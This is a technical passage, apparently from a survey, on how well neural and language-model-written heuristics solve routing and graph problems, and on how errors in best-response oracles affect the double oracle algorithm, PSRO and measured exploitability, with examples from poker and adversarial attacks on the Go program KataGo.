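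Networks can also do worse than the simple rules they were meant to improve. Random insertion takes towns in random order and puts each one where it adds the least length to the route. L2C-Insert is a network trained to insert towns, using examples in which the towns were evenly spread. On maps with fewer than 1,000 towns, Ba and colleagues measured a gap of 4 per cent for the network and 11 per cent for random insertion. On maps with at least 10,000 towns, the gap was 31 per cent for the network and 16 per cent for random insertion.

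Changing the kind of distance can affect a solver's results as much as changing the size of the problem. Feng and colleagues tested a network called RRNCO on problems where the trip from one town to another may be longer than the trip back. Its gap was 1.4 per cent with 131 towns and 15 per cent with 323 to 932, while LKH's gap stayed below 0.1 per cent. They also trained a graph network to predict useful junctions for Steiner trees. It learned quickly with straight-line distances in the plane but made no progress on other graphs.

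But unfamiliar instances can't fully explain the poor results, because most of the networks Wu and colleagues tested did worse than KaMIS on the same kind of graph they had trained on.

### Instances altered to mislead the network

A random test may miss the instances on which a solver does worst. Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021) were the first to search for such instances systematically, in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*. The search was difficult because altering a map usually changes the optimal tour, and solving every altered map again would take too long.

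They avoided this by adding towns in carefully chosen places. If the optimal tour goes directly from P to Q, and going through a new town Z adds less distance between P and Q than between any other pair of towns, then the new optimal tour is the old one with Z inserted between P and Q. This is because removing Z from any tour of the new map leaves a tour of the old map, which is at least as long as the old optimum. Putting Z back adds at least as much distance as inserting it between P and Q, so no tour of the new map can be shorter.

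The researchers then used the network's gradients to move the added towns to where its predictions were worst. On maps of 20 towns, five added towns were enough to raise one network's average gap above 2 per cent. That gap is modest, but a simple insertion heuristic does about as well on ordinary maps.

NeuroSAT, a network that predicts whether a logical formula has a solution, was much more fragile. An attack that changed 0.2 per cent of the literals (the appearances of variables in a formula, negated or not) made NeuroSAT miss more than half of the formulas that had a solution, while random changes of the same size had almost no effect. Further training on altered formulas helped only a little, raising accuracy under attack from 50 to 54 per cent on the smaller formulas.

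Both of those networks had learned from solved examples, but networks trained by reinforcement learning have the same weakness. In *Collaboration! Towards Robust Neural Methods for Routing Problems*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2024) altered maps of 100 towns to attack POMO, a well-known routing network, and its tours became much worse. Training POMO on the altered maps made it more robust but worsened its tours on ordinary maps. Training several networks together reduced this trade-off.

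Other attacks keep track of the optimum in different ways. *Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes one that lowers some of the costs in an instance. This can't raise the optimum, so if the cost of the network's answer rises, the answer must be further from the optimum than before.

An attack of this kind proves that a solver's worst error is at least as large as the error it found, but it can't put an upper limit on the worst error. If a search for bad maps finds none, there may be none, or the search may have been too weak. Classical heuristics also have bad instances, such as the maps on which 2-opt ends with a very long tour. Mathematicians had to construct those, whereas a computer can use a neural network's gradients to search for the network's bad instances automatically.

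### Heuristics written by language models

A language model can write a solver as an ordinary program, test it, and revise it based on the results. Feng and colleagues tried three such methods with OpenAI's o4-mini, allowing about 64 rounds of revision. One program beat KaMIS on the easier independent set instances, with a gap of 1.30 per cent compared with 1.51 per cent for KaMIS. Another narrowly beat the leading classical solver on the harder vehicle routing instances.

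The results varied widely, however. On the harder dominating set instances, one method's program had a gap of 6 per cent and another's had a gap of 95 per cent. The programs mostly combined known techniques. The one that beat KaMIS first shrinks the graph, then solves the remainder exactly if it is small and uses local search otherwise.

Newer models can work on a whole solver instead of a single function. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (November 2026) tested four coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra, in *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* The agents had to write solvers from scratch or improve existing ones for the travelling salesman problem, a factory scheduling problem called permutation flow-shop, and three industrial problems from the ROADEF/EURO competitions.

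When the agents started from scratch, they beat the human-designed algorithms on flow-shop scheduling but remained far behind expert solvers on the travelling salesman problem and two of the industrial problems. They did better when they started from a good solver, and in several cases the improvements also worked on instances they had not seen. But their improvement to EAX, a leading genetic algorithm for the travelling salesman problem, was no greater than a person could get by adjusting one of its parameters.

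Programs can also carry over to larger maps than the ones used to design them. *Teacher-Aware Evolution of Heuristic Programs from Learned Optimization Policies* (2026) develops routing heuristics on maps with 50 towns, using a trained network as a teacher. These heuristics outperformed those from two earlier methods that use language models, both on maps with 200 towns and on standard benchmark maps.

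None of these programs has a useful proved bound on its answers. But they are ordinary code, so someone could read one and try to prove a bound, which is much harder to do for a neural network with half a million weights.

### What a measured average is worth

All these results are averages over particular, often small, collections of instances. Wu and colleagues used eight random graphs for each combination of size and density, and Feng and colleagues used between 10 and 60 instances for each set. Famous benchmark maps also aren't a random sample from any population, so we can't use results like Hoeffding's inequality to predict the average on next year's maps. Even a perfectly measured average gives no useful bound on the error for any one map.

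For many users, though, the average matters most. Suppose a delivery company drives 250 rounds a year, and the best route for each is 100 km long. Using a heuristic with an average gap of 1 per cent, it would drive 25,250 km. An algorithm with a guaranteed ratio of 3/2 ensures only that the total won't exceed 37,500 km. If the heuristic doubled the length of one route, the company would drive about 100 km more, which is 0.4 per cent of the year's total. It would also notice the mistake and could fix it.

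A proved ratio of one half can be even less useful. If the best patrol scores 100, the best approximation algorithm for orienteering on general networks guarantees a score of only a little less than 50. A heuristic that averages 99 on test maps is clearly the better choice if the new map resembles them. The approximation algorithm will usually exceed its guarantee, so the fair comparison is between their measured averages, and the heuristic often wins that too.

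The argument is weaker for an oracle, because a rare failure can determine the outcome of the game. The network that never returns the route AC has an average loss of 6 per cent on random attacker strategies but a loss of 25 per cent in the game, because the outer algorithm stops at a value of 1/2 instead of 2/3.

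## How many best responses does it take to solve a game?

An exact oracle would have avoided that loss, but it can take hours to compute one reply when the routing problem is hard, so it matters how many replies the outer algorithm needs. We assume for now that every reply is a true best response.

### The double oracle algorithm

In 2003 McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced the double oracle algorithm in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*. They wanted to plan paths for a robot crossing a building where an opponent had hidden sensors. The robot has far too many possible paths to list, but a standard shortest-path algorithm quickly finds the best path against any given mixture of sensor positions. Their algorithm works for any finite zero-sum game:

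1. Choose one strategy for each player. These strategies form a small game.
2. Solve the small game exactly by linear programming, which gives a mixed strategy for each player.
3. Find each player's best response to the other's mixed strategy among all the strategies of the full game.
4. Add any best response that the small game lacks and go back to step 2. If it lacks neither, stop.

Step 3 also gives bounds on the value of the game, v. Against the attacker's current mixture, the defender can get no more than the payoff of its best response, so that payoff is an upper bound on v. The defender's current mixture guarantees at least its payoff against the attacker's best response, so that payoff is a lower bound. The difference between these bounds is the exploitability of the current pair of mixtures, and a user who only needs an ε-equilibrium can stop once it is at most ε.

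Here is the patrol game with three targets, starting from route AB and target A. When several responses are equally good, the oracle returns one already in the small game if there is one.

| Round | Routes | Targets | Value of the small game | Bounds on v | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AB | A | 1 | 0 to 1 | Target C |
| 2 | AB | A, C | 0 | 0 to 1 | Route BC |
| 3 | AB, BC | A, C | 1/2 | 1/2 to 1 | Route AC |
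| 4 | AB, BC, AC | A, C | 1 | 0 to 1 | Target B |
| 5 | AB, BC, AC | A, B, C | 2/3 | 2/3 to 2/3 | Nothing |

In round 2, BC and AC are equally good replies to an attack on C, and the oracle happens to return BC. In round 4, the defender can get 1 by always patrolling AC, but only because the attacker doesn't have target B yet. Exploitability rises from 1/2 to 1 in that round, so someone who had to stop there would do better with the defender's mixture from round 3.

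McMahan and colleagues also describe a simpler version for games where one player has few choices. It includes all of that player's choices from the start and adds strategies only for the other player. With all three targets included, the values of the successive small games are 0, 1/2 and 2/3. The value never falls, because having an extra route can't hurt the defender.

### Why the algorithm stops, and how late

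Suppose the small game already contains both best responses. The defender can't gain by switching to any route in the small game, because the current pair is an equilibrium there. One of those routes is the best response in the full game, so the defender can't gain by switching to any route at all. The same is true of the attacker, so the pair is an equilibrium of the full game.

If the small game lacks a best response, the round adds at least one new strategy. A finite game has finitely many strategies, so the algorithm must eventually stop. *CAP-DO* (2026) states that the number of additions is therefore at most the number of strategies missing from the first small game. The run on the patrol game started with two of the six strategies and added the other four, which is the most this limit allows.

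For a patrol with 10²⁷ possible routes, the same proof gives a limit of about 10²⁷ rounds. In practice the algorithm usually stops much sooner. On McMahan and colleagues' seven test problems, it took between 14 and 47 rounds. On a map of 54 by 45 cells with 328 possible sensor placements, the algorithm took 8.4 seconds, while a linear program for the whole game took 104 seconds. Most paths never enter the small game because a path with loops or long detours is never a best response. Finding the robot's paths took at least 90 per cent of the running time, even though finding a shortest path is an easy problem.

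### Games that need exponentially many rounds

Some games take a very long time to solve only if we want an exact equilibrium. Suppose one player picks a string of k bits and the other tries to guess the whole string. In equilibrium, the first player picks all 2ᵏ strings with equal probability, so the double oracle algorithm has to add them all. Zhang and Sandholm (2024) point out in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* that the algorithm reaches an ε-equilibrium of this game in a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε.

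They also construct games where accepting an approximate equilibrium doesn't help. In one, both players choose a number from 0 to n − 1. The player with the bigger number wins 1 point from the other, or 2 points if it is bigger by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both to choose n − 1.

Suppose both players start with 0. The best response to 0 is 1, because it wins 2 points and any larger number wins only 1. Once both players have 0 and 1, both choose 1 in the equilibrium of the small game, and the best response to that is 2. The algorithm therefore goes through all n numbers one at a time. Until it reaches the last one, each player could gain 2 points by switching, so stopping early gives a poor approximation. Random starting numbers don't help much, since the expected number of rounds still grows in proportion to n.

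The number of rounds becomes exponential in the size of the game's description if the players choose their numbers in binary, one bit at a time, without seeing each other's bits. The description then grows in proportion to the number of bits, k, while n is 2ᵏ. With 40 bits, the algorithm needs about 10¹² rounds if it starts from the lowest number, although the equilibrium strategy is to choose 1 for every bit. No rule for breaking ties can prevent this, because every best response and every small-game equilibrium along the way is unique. By contrast, Zhang and Sandholm's proofs for games that form a tree of moves assume that ties are broken in the worst possible way.

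Replying to a mixture other than the small game's equilibrium does not avoid the worst case if the rule for choosing that mixture uses only the small game's payoffs. For any such rule, *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a game with N strategies per player where the algorithm either adds every strategy or never reaches an equilibrium. Another rule can solve such a game in a few rounds if the equilibrium mixes few strategies, but it needs the payoffs of the full game, which nobody can list when the game is large.

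In *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, Hazan and Koren (2015) proved a limit on the speed of every algorithm of this general kind. They consider games with N strategies per player and payoffs between 0 and 1. An algorithm can look up the payoff of any pair of strategies or obtain a best response to any mixture, each in one unit of time. Their algorithm finds an ε-equilibrium in time of about √N/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, and they prove that no algorithm can take much less than √N time in general, even if it only has to get within 1/4 of the game's value.

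The lower bound comes from the problem of finding the lowest of N points whose heights are hidden, where each step reveals at most a slightly lower neighbour of the current point. David Aldous showed in 1983 that this can take about √N steps. Hazan and Koren construct games where a best response is no more useful than one of these steps.

The square root is a big improvement on N, but it is still exponential when N is the number of routes. There are 1.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose twenty of two hundred targets, which makes √N 4 × 10¹³. At a thousand requests a second, that many requests would take about 1,300 years. This limit applies to games with no special structure and huge strategy sets on both sides, so it doesn't rule out faster methods for patrol games.

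### Could the number of rounds be logarithmic?

For a fixed ε, every zero-sum game has an ε-equilibrium that mixes only O(log N) strategies. Hazan and Koren's lower bound rules out finding one in a logarithmic number of rounds with an ordinary best-response oracle, but Dziwoki and Horčík (2026) show in *Perturbing Best Responses in Zero-Sum Games* that a modified oracle makes this possible.

Their oracle adds a random amount to each strategy's payoff before it picks the best one. They use it in a version of fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly responds to the average of the opponent's past choices. The expected number of rounds is then proportional to (log N)/ε². For N = 1.6 × 10²⁷ strategies per player and ε = 0.05, their proof gives runs of about 70,000 rounds, and each run succeeds with probability at least 1/2.

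A simpler version of the number game shows why randomness helps. Any bigger number wins 1 point, so all bigger numbers are equally good replies. Without randomness, an oracle may always return the next number up. A perturbed oracle picks one of the bigger numbers at random, which on average halves the remaining distance to the top. Dziwoki and Horčík prove that the double oracle algorithm then needs at most 1 + 4 ln n rounds on average, which is 112 for 40-bit numbers.

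However, the oracle needs a separate random amount for every strategy, so in a path-planning game a straightforward implementation has to go through every route. A faster method is to perturb the weight of each street and then run an ordinary route solver. This reduced the number of rounds in the paper's experiments with a path-planning game, but the proof doesn't cover this method. The paper also leaves open whether perturbation makes the double oracle algorithm logarithmic in every game. In games with random payoffs, perturbation didn't help, and large perturbations sometimes made things worse.

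*The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) avoids the implementation problem by assuming that each call to a perturbed oracle takes one unit of time. *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games* (2026) cites methods that instead solve a game with about log N/ε requests, each returning the payoffs of all the strategies at once, but a reply listing 10²⁷ payoffs would be too large to store.

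### When only one player has a huge strategy set

The patrol game is easier because the attacker has only m targets to choose from, however many routes the defender has. The attacker can use the multiplicative weights method, while the defender uses the oracle.

The attacker gives every target a weight of 1. In each round, the attacker hits each target with a probability proportional to its weight, and the oracle returns the defender's best route against those probabilities. The attacker then multiplies each target's weight by e^(−ηf), where f is the defender's payoff if that target is hit and η is a small positive number. Targets on the route therefore lose weight, and the attacker gradually shifts towards targets the defender has neglected.

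To see how well this works, we can follow the total weight, which starts at m. Let F be the defender's expected payoff in a round. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, that round multiplies the total weight by at most e^(−ηF + η²). After T rounds, the total is therefore at most

m × e^(−η × (sum of F) + η²T)

Now take any single target, and let L be the defender's total payoff if the attacker had hit it in every round. Its weight is e^(−ηL), which can't be more than the total weight. Taking logarithms and dividing by η gives

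sum of F ≤ L + (ln m)/η + ηT

The attacker's average result is therefore at most (ln m)/(ηT) + η worse than that of the best single target. Setting η to √(ln m/T) makes this 2√(ln m/T), which equals ε when

T = 4 ln m/ε²

In the final pair of strategies, the defender picks one of the T returned routes at random and the attacker plays the average of the T mixtures. Each route was a best response, so the defender's average payoff during the run was at least v. Against any single target, the defender's expected payoff from the random choice is at least that average minus ε, and so at least v − ε. Against the attacker's averaged mixture, no route gives the defender more than the average payoff during the run, so the exploitability of the final pair is at most ε.

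With 1,000 targets and an ε of 0.05, T is 4 × 6.91/0.0025, or about 11,000 oracle calls. The number of routes doesn't appear in the formula. A million targets would only double the number of calls, but halving ε would quadruple it. *Online Double Oracle* (Dinh, Yang and colleagues, 2021) quotes a sharper bound for multiplicative weights that reduces the 11,000 calls to about 1,400.

These are guarantees, but the double oracle algorithm may be faster on a particular game. For the game with three targets and the same ε, the formula gives about 1,760 calls, while the double oracle algorithm found the exact equilibrium with five calls to the defender's oracle.

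The method becomes impractical if the attacker also has a huge strategy set. If the attacker hits ten of the 1,000 targets at once, there are 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose them. The number of rounds rises only to about 86,000, but the attacker has to update a weight for every one of those choices in each round.

### Equilibria are as hard as best responses

The proof of Xu's equivalence between equilibria and best responses in patrol games has two directions. One of them also gives a way to find an exact equilibrium, instead of one within ε.

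The attacker wants to choose probabilities for the targets that minimise the defender's best payoff. This is a linear program that minimises a number r, with one constraint for each route requiring r to be at least the defender's payoff from that route. There are far too many routes to list, but we can check a proposed solution by using the oracle to find the best route against the proposed probabilities. If that route's payoff is at most r, the proposal satisfies every constraint, and otherwise it breaks that route's constraint. The ellipsoid method, a general algorithm for linear programs, needs only polynomially many such checks, so the whole computation runs in polynomial time if the oracle does.

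For the other direction, suppose we could quickly compute equilibria for any payoffs. We could then test whether the defender can cover each target with at least a given probability. In the game with three targets, take probabilities of 0.9 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.5 for C, and let the defender earn 1/0.9 for covering A when it is attacked, 1/0.7 for B and 1/0.5 for C. A defender who covers the targets with exactly these probabilities gets an expected payoff of 1 whichever target the attacker picks, so the value of the game is at least 1 if and only if the defender can cover every target at least that often. The value here is about 0.95, so the defender can't, because the probabilities add up to 2.1 and each patrol covers only two targets.

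A classical theorem turns a fast test of this kind into a fast way to find the feasible patrol with the largest total weight, for any weights. That is the defender's best-response problem, so a fast method for finding equilibria would solve it too.

### When reinforcement learning replaces the exact oracle

If exact best responses take too long to compute, researchers often train a neural network to play against the opponent's current mixture and add the trained network to the small game as a new strategy. Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced this approach, called policy-space response oracles (PSRO), in 2017. It generalises the double oracle algorithm, as the survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains. The user can choose a different mixture to reply to, find the reply by any approximate method, and estimate payoffs by simulation. Methods inspired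 by PSRO have played StarCraft and a version of the board game Stratego at a very high level.

PSRO has a weaker version of the double oracle algorithm's guarantee. It eventually reaches an equilibrium if the game is finite, the algorithm replies to the small game's equilibrium, and training always has some chance of finding an improvement when one exists. But that chance may be tiny, and when training finds no improvement, we can't tell whether none exists or training missed it. The survey calls the result a "resource-bounded" equilibrium, meaning only that no improvement was found with the computing power available.

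Dinh and colleagues compare the running times of several methods and list PSRO's total running time as unknown because it uses approximate best responses. Their method, online double oracle, runs multiplicative weights on the strategies found so far and restarts with equal weights whenever it adds a strategy. With exact responses, the number of rounds grows with k log k/ε², where k is the number of strategies it ends up with. In the worst case, that is every strategy in the game.

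In *Virtual Double Oracle*, Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki (2026) avoid the restarts by giving each new strategy the weight it would have had if it had been there from the beginning, which they calculate from the opponent's average past play. This removes the logarithm from the bound if adding strategies doesn't disturb the weights too much, a condition that their experiments support. But they bound exploitability only against the strategies found so far, so the bound doesn't account for a good route that the oracle has never returned.

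The time needed to solve a game is roughly the number of rounds multiplied by the time each oracle call takes, and either factor can lack a useful bound. In the number game, each best response is easy to compute, but the double oracle algorithm needs exponentially many of them. For a patrol with 1,000 targets, about 11,000 exact responses are enough, but there is no useful bound on how long an exact solver takes to find each one. At an hour each, they would take 15 months. A trained network that answers in a fifth of a second would make 11,000 calls in about 37 minutes, but that many calls are only guaranteed to be enough if the responses are exact. If the network never returns a route that the defender needs, the algorithm cannot solve the game, however many calls it makes.

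## What does an additive error in the oracle do to the equilibrium?

The round counts for the double oracle algorithm and for multiplicative weights assumed exact best responses. Suppose instead that the defender's oracle always returns a route within ε₁ of the best one, and the attacker's oracle a target within ε₂ of the best one. If we know ε₁ and ε₂, we can still prove a bound on the exploitability of the final strategies. With a heuristic or a trained network we usually don't know them, so the same calculation is of little use.

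### How the errors add up

Suppose the double oracle algorithm has just solved a small game. Let R be the defender's payoff from playing the oracle's new route against the attacker's current mixture, and let S be the defender's payoff from playing their current mixture against the oracle's new target. The algorithm measures exploitability as R − S and stops when this is at most ε.

The best possible route earns at most R + ε₁, because the oracle is never further off than that. The attacker's best target leaves the defender with at least S − ε₂. The true exploitability is therefore at most

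(R + ε₁) − (S − ε₂) = (R − S) + ε₁ + ε₂

Exploitability is the sum of the two players' possible gains, neither of which is negative. When the algorithm stops, exploitability is at most ε + ε₁ + ε₂, so neither player can gain more than that. The result is an (ε + ε₁ + ε₂)-equilibrium.

For example, suppose R is 0.62 and S is 0.60. The attacker's oracle is exact because it tries every target, and the defender's oracle returns a route whose payoff is within 0.05 of the best. The best route then earns at most 0.67, so the exploitability is at most 0.07 and the value of the game lies between 0.60 and 0.67.

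Only the errors in the last round affect the bound, so an oracle that is off by 0.05 in each of 500 rounds adds 0.05 to it, not 25. But a single bad answer can make the algorithm stop too early.

Multiplicative weights is less sensitive to a single mistake. Each route earns at least v minus that round's error, and the rest of the earlier proof is unchanged, so the final exploitability is at most ε plus the average error over all rounds. In a run of 11,000 calls with payoffs between 0 and 1, one completely useless answer adds less than 0.0001 to this bound. An oracle that makes the same mistake every time harms both methods.

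An approximate oracle can return a route that is worse than those the algorithm already has, which can make R − S negative. True exploitability is never negative, so if R − S is negative, the oracles' errors must add up to at least its absolute value. Li and colleagues discard worse responses and keep the old strategies.

### Does the algorithm always stop?

Li and colleagues prove the same bound for games where the defender has finitely many routes but the attacker has a continuum of choices. In their patrol game, the attacker sets nine numbers between 0 and 1, which shift the attack probabilities of the targets. The payoff must change continuously with the attacker's choice. Because the attacker has infinitely many strategies, they also need to prove that the algorithm stops when ε is positive.

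Their argument for this has a gap. They first show that the exploitability of the successive small-game equilibria tends to 0 if every response is exact. They then note that approximate responses can only lower the measured exploitability, and conclude that it must eventually fall below ε. But the limit they use applies to runs that add exact best responses. A run that adds approximate ones goes through different small games, and its true exploitability may never approach 0. For instance, if the oracle in the three-target game never returns AC, the true exploitability gets stuck at 1/2.

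The conclusion is still correct, and we can prove it directly. Suppose the measured exploitability is above ε, so the algorithm continues. Then either the new route earns more than ε/2 above the value of the small game, or the attacker's new choice keeps the defender's payoff more than ε/2 below that value.

If the route earns more, it must be new, because no route already in the small game can earn more than the value at equilibrium. There are finitely many routes, so this can happen only finitely many times.

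If the attacker's new choice does better, it holds the defender more than ε/2 below the value of the small game. No earlier choice holds the defender below that value, so the new choice's payoff differs from each earlier one's by more than ε/2. Payoffs change continuously and the set of choices is closed and bounded, so there is a distance δ such that the payoffs of two choices closer than δ never differ by more than ε/2 against any route. The new choice is therefore at least δ from every earlier one, and a bounded set can contain only finitely many points that far apart.

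ε₁ and ε₂ don't appear in this proof. The algorithm stops even if the oracle picks routes at random, so stopping is no evidence of a good result. The proof also gives no practical limit on the number of rounds. If δ is 0.1, there are more than two billion possible choices for the attacker's nine numbers alone.

With ε set to 0, a run against a continuum may go on forever. Its limit is then only sure to be an equilibrium to within the larger of ε₁ and ε₂. This bound appears partway through the proof by Li and colleagues, but their stated result is stronger. It says the strategies approach an ε₁-equilibrium, so the error of the attacker's oracle wouldn't affect the limit. The stronger result doesn't hold in general. Suppose the defender has only one route, and the attacker picks a number from 0 to 1, which the defender loses. The attacker's best choice is 1, but an oracle with an ε₂ of 1/2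 might return 1/2, then 5/8, then 11/16 and so on towards 3/4, as a network might if it trained a little longer each round. Each answer improves on the last, so the algorithm never stops, and it approaches a choice from which the attacker could still gain 1/4. The stated result would make this limit an exact equilibrium, because ε₁ is 0 when the defender has no other route to miss.

### A false stop in the patrol game

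If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, every oracle meets the definition with an ε₁ of 1. The theorem then allows an exploitability of 1, which is already the maximum. The theorem is useful only if we can prove that the oracle meets the definition with a smaller ε₁.

In the earlier three-target game with the oracle that never finds AC, the algorithm stops when the defender mixes AB and BC equally and the attacker mixes A and C equally, because neither oracle finds an improvement.

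| | Measured with the weak oracle | True |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's best reply | AB or BC, worth 1/2 | AC, worth 1 |
| Defender's payoff after the attacker's best reply | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Exploitability | 0 | 1/2 |
| Value of the game | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The theorem holds here. Since ε and ε₂ are both 0 and ε₁ is 1/2, it bounds exploitability by 1/2, which is the true value. But someone who sees only the output cannot tell that ε₁ is 1/2 without finding AC or proving a bound on the payoff of any missing route.

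If an oracle returns routes only from a limited set, the algorithm solves a different game with only those routes, and it may solve that game perfectly. If the oracle returns only AB, the attacker always hits C, the algorithm stops at a value of 0, and the measured exploitability is again 0. The true exploitability is 1, because BC would stop every attack. A measured exploitability of 0 can therefore occur with any true exploitability.

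The defender's strategy in the table still secures 1/2, because the attacker's oracle checked every target. That is 1/6 less than the value of the game. The other 1/3 of the exploitability comes from the attacker's mixture, against which a defender who knew about AC would earn 1 instead of 2/3.

Errors in the defender's oracle can make the defender miss a better strategy, but errors in the attacker's oracle are more dangerous for the defender because they can leave a flaw in the defender's chosen strategy undetected. If the attacker's oracle always left out target C, for example, always patrolling AB would seem to stop every attack, but a real attacker who hit C would succeed every time.

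### Measured exploitability is a lower bound

An oracle's response is a strategy that the player could really use, so the player can gain at least as much as the oracle found. Together with the theorem, this gives

measured exploitability ≤ true exploitability ≤ measured exploitability + ε₁ + ε₂

Without ε₁ and ε₂, we have only the left-hand inequality. A high measured exploitability then proves the strategies are poor, but a low one doesn't prove they are good. Bighashdel and colleagues make the same point about PSRO, the version of the double oracle algorithm that trains its responses.

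Since every response gives a lower bound on exploitability, we can try several and keep the highest bound. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which trains strategies for games with up to thousands of players, trains two responses by different reinforcement learning methods, builds a third by looking one step ahead, and uses the one with the highest payoff. It describes the result as a lower bound. The bound is guaranteed only if the payoffs are accurate. If we estimate them from simulated games, the estimate can exceed the true value by chance, especially when we pick the best of several.

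In some games an approximate search does give an upper bound. *Incremental Multiple Oracle* (Martin and Sandholm, 2026) presents an algorithm related to double oracle that gradually improves a fixed number of strategies and never needs a full best response. The paper measures exploitability by trying every point on a fine grid. In one of its games, each player picks a point on a line of length 1, and moving a point changes the payoff by at most about 3.84 times the distance moved. The best point on a grid of 1,001 would therefore earn within 0.002 of the best response's payoff. But a grid that fine would need about 10²⁷ points if each strategy consisted of nine numbers, and routes don't lie on a line where neighbouring ones earn similar payoffs.

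### Trained responses compared with exact ones

We can measure how far a lower bound falls short only in games where we can also compute the exact value. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) made this comparison in *Approximate Exploitability*. They froze one player's strategy and trained a network, combined with a tree search, to beat it. The search could look up how the frozen player would act, which gave it a considerable advantage.

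In Leduc poker, a tiny version of the game, the trained response found 86 per cent of the true exploitability of a player who acts at random, and 93 per cent for a player trained by reinforcement learning. In Liar's Dice, it found 94 and 97 per cent. These are good results, but exact best responses in such small games are very quick to compute. In Leduc poker, computing one takes 30 microseconds, while the trained response took 150 seconds.

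The researchers also tested three strategies in a simplified form of two-player Texas hold'em with about 4 × 10¹³ decision points. The strategies are so simple that their exploitability can be worked out by hand. For comparison, the researchers used local best response, a method people had designed for poker. It looks a short way ahead and judges positions by assuming that the opponent will keep calling. The table gives exploitability in big blinds (the larger compulsory bet) per game.

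| Strategy tested | Trained response | Local best response | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 1.61 | 2.31 | 2.33 |
| Acts at random | 8.71 | 5.69 | 8.80 |

Each method found almost all of the exploitability in two cases and missed about a third of it in the other. The trained response makes the player who always calls look nearly as hard to exploit as the one who always folds, although the true figure is more than 50% higher. Local best response does well against the caller because its assumption about the opponent happens to be correct. Neither method's output shows which of its three figures is inaccurate.

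Matches against strong opponents are an even weaker test. Timbers and colleagues played their trained Leduc player against a nearly perfect equilibrium strategy, which won only about 30 per cent of what a best response would have won. An equilibrium strategy is designed to limit losses against every opponent, not to exploit a particular opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each move with equal probability only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock.

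### Go programs that seemed unbeatable

Nobody can compute an exact best response in Go, because the game has around 10¹⁷⁰ positions. For years, the best evidence that Go programs were hard to exploit was that they beat everyone. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether they really were hard to exploit by training networks solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available program at the time.

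Their first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game while it was behind on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, and was trained with 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. After the researchers added a rule that prevented the trick, this adversary lost all 1,000 of its games. If they had measured exploitability with that adversary alone, the repaired program would have appeared unexploitable.

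They trained another adversary against the repaired program, and it found a different weakness. KataGo misjudges large groups of its own stones that form a ring, and often doesn't detect that it is losing one until a move before the capture. This adversary won 97.3 per cent of games against the original KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The adversary loses to amateurs. As far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the weakness before, although KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals used it.

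KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the new version never lost to the old adversary. They then trained that adversary further, with 8 per cent of the computing power used for the defence, and its win rate rose from 0 to 92 per cent using a variation of the same attack.

Tseng and colleagues also alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, in a loop that resembles the double oracle algorithm. In three of the rounds, the adversary trained against the newest defender did relatively badly, which made that defender look robust. The final adversary could beat every defender in the series, including those three. The researchers concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training. A fresh adversary won 81 per cent of games against the final defender when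 that defender searched 512 positions per move, despite being trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power.

These failures are errors in the attacker's oracle. An attack existed, but earlier searches missed it, so the defender looked safer than it was. We can't infer from these failures how often the same error occurs in patrol games, where an attacker with a short list of targets can try them all.

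### Exact exploitability in larger games

An exact best response is fairly easy to compute for many card and board games. We fix the opponent's strategy, then work backwards from the end of the game, choosing the best move in each information state, which is everything a player knows at that point. The running time grows with the size of the game, so this method works as long as the game is small enough to traverse in full.

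*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) presents fast programs for this calculation in five games with between 6 and 27 million information states, including a version of noughts and crosses in which the players can't see each other's moves. Each calculation takes less than two minutes. Most earlier papers had used Leduc poker, which has only 936 information states, for exact measurements. In larger games, they had relied on approximate responses or on matches between programs.

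PSRO did badly when measured exactly. On four of the five games, half of the 50 PSRO settings tried scored about 0.99 or worse, where the maximum of 1 means that a best response wins every game. Simpler methods, in which a network improves mostly by playing against itself, did much better, even though researchers had long regarded them as unsound for such games.

We can't attribute all of this to weak oracles, because every run was limited to 10 million steps and PSRO may have needed more rounds. Training each response for longer made the results worse, perhaps because there was time for fewer responses. The researchers tested only the original PSRO, not its many later variants, and warn that other settings might do better. Still, the experiment shows that PSRO's convergence theorem guarantees little about a run of ordinary length.

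*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses exact exploitability, in games more than 10,000 times larger than Leduc poker. Its training method had at least 15 per cent lower exploitability than the alternatives tested. For games too large to traverse completely, the paper still compares programs by playing them against each other.

The same shortcut doesn't work for the patrol game, because with 200 targets there are far too many combinations of visited targets and current position to work backwards through. Measuring exploitability exactly requires an exact solver for the route problem, which the fast oracle was meant to replace.

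### What a stronger search can and can't prove

A stronger search narrows the gap. In the hold'em table, the better of the two responses finds at least 98.9 per cent of the true exploitability for every strategy. In the smaller poker games, Timbers and colleagues found that the number of positions their search examined made a huge difference. If ten different networks trained as oracles for the patrol game all fail to find a better route, that is stronger evidence that none exists than a single failure would be.

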